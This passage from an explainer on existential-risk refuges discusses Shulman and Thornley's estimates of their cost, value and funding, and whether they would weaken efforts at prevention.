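Advocates of refuges can reply that a measure may rank lower and still be worth some money. Shulman and Thornley propose spending up to 400 billion dollars over ten years on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and a refuge at Jebari's lowest price would add half a per cent to that bill. Respirators also go unused if nobody knows that a disease is spreading, but a refuge that is always closed would still protect the people inside in some of those cases. Respirators would give much weaker protection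 against mirror bacteria living outdoors, and none against a rogue AI's drones.

Defences can also make one another less useful. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research that halved the first chance would cut the total by half a percentage point. If a detection network had already halved the second chance, the same research would cut the total by only a quarter of a percentage point.

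Refuges become less valuable as prevention improves, because fewer catastrophes remain for them to survive. Early detection lowers their value in the same way, but it also raises it by giving a refuge time to close. If early detection halved the chance that everyone outside died but tripled the refuge's chance of surviving, the refuge would become 50% more valuable.

### Who would pay?

Governments often judge safety measures by what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. A refuge does very badly on this test. The American government values one life at about $11.8 million, and Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. If a refuge always worked and its 150 residents would otherwise have died, it would save 2.8 lives per decade on average. Those lives would be worth about $33 million, while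 the refuge would cost at least $2 billion to build.

They therefore call refuges a "pure longtermist good", meaning something that does little for people alive today but improves humanity's long-term prospects. They would have governments count what citizens are willing to pay for such goods for moral reasons, but do not think governments should impose large costs on voters for their sake. The US Justice Department set a precedent when it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Charities might raise less than people are willing to give, because some would contribute only if they knew others were contributing too.

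If each American were willing to pay 5 dollars a year, the total would be 1.65 billion dollars a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough to build extensive refuges. That would fund one refuge about every 15 months at Jebari's lowest price, or one every 12 years at the highest, before running costs.

It is unclear whether people would pay even 5 dollars. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. These answers show that many people care about extinction once they think about it, but respondents did not have to pay anything to express that concern.

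Private buyers already pay for shelters, but only to protect themselves. A company that sells places has little reason to choose residents for their farming skills or to keep them inside before a catastrophe starts.

### Would refuges weaken prevention?

A common worry is that people with a place in a refuge will care less about preventing the disaster. This is most plausible for leaders and the very rich, who have the most influence over prevention. But they already have bunkers, and a permanently staffed refuge would not give them more places, because it would house its crew and not the politicians who paid for it.

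Some indirect evidence suggests that refuges are not the main obstacle to prevention. New Zealand's government was slow to prepare for the 2026 oil crisis even though it had no refuge to fall back on. The survey about extinction also suggests that discussing what a refuge is for could make people more concerned. Neither measures how people behave after getting a place in a shelter. The worry that refuges hinder prevention is more concrete among governments, because a large shelter programme could arouse suspicion, which might make agreements on biological weapons harder to reach.

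By a rough calculation, a refuge with an 18 per cent chance of surviving the worst pandemics, and a 50 per cent chance of then rebuilding, would prevent 9 per cent of the cases in which humanity is lost. If having the refuge weakened prevention enough to make those pandemics 10 per cent more likely, the benefit would disappear. If the refuge had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving, an increase of half a per cent would cancel the benefit. Weaker prevention would also lead to more deaths in pandemics that humanity survives, and a refuge for 150 people could not make up for them.
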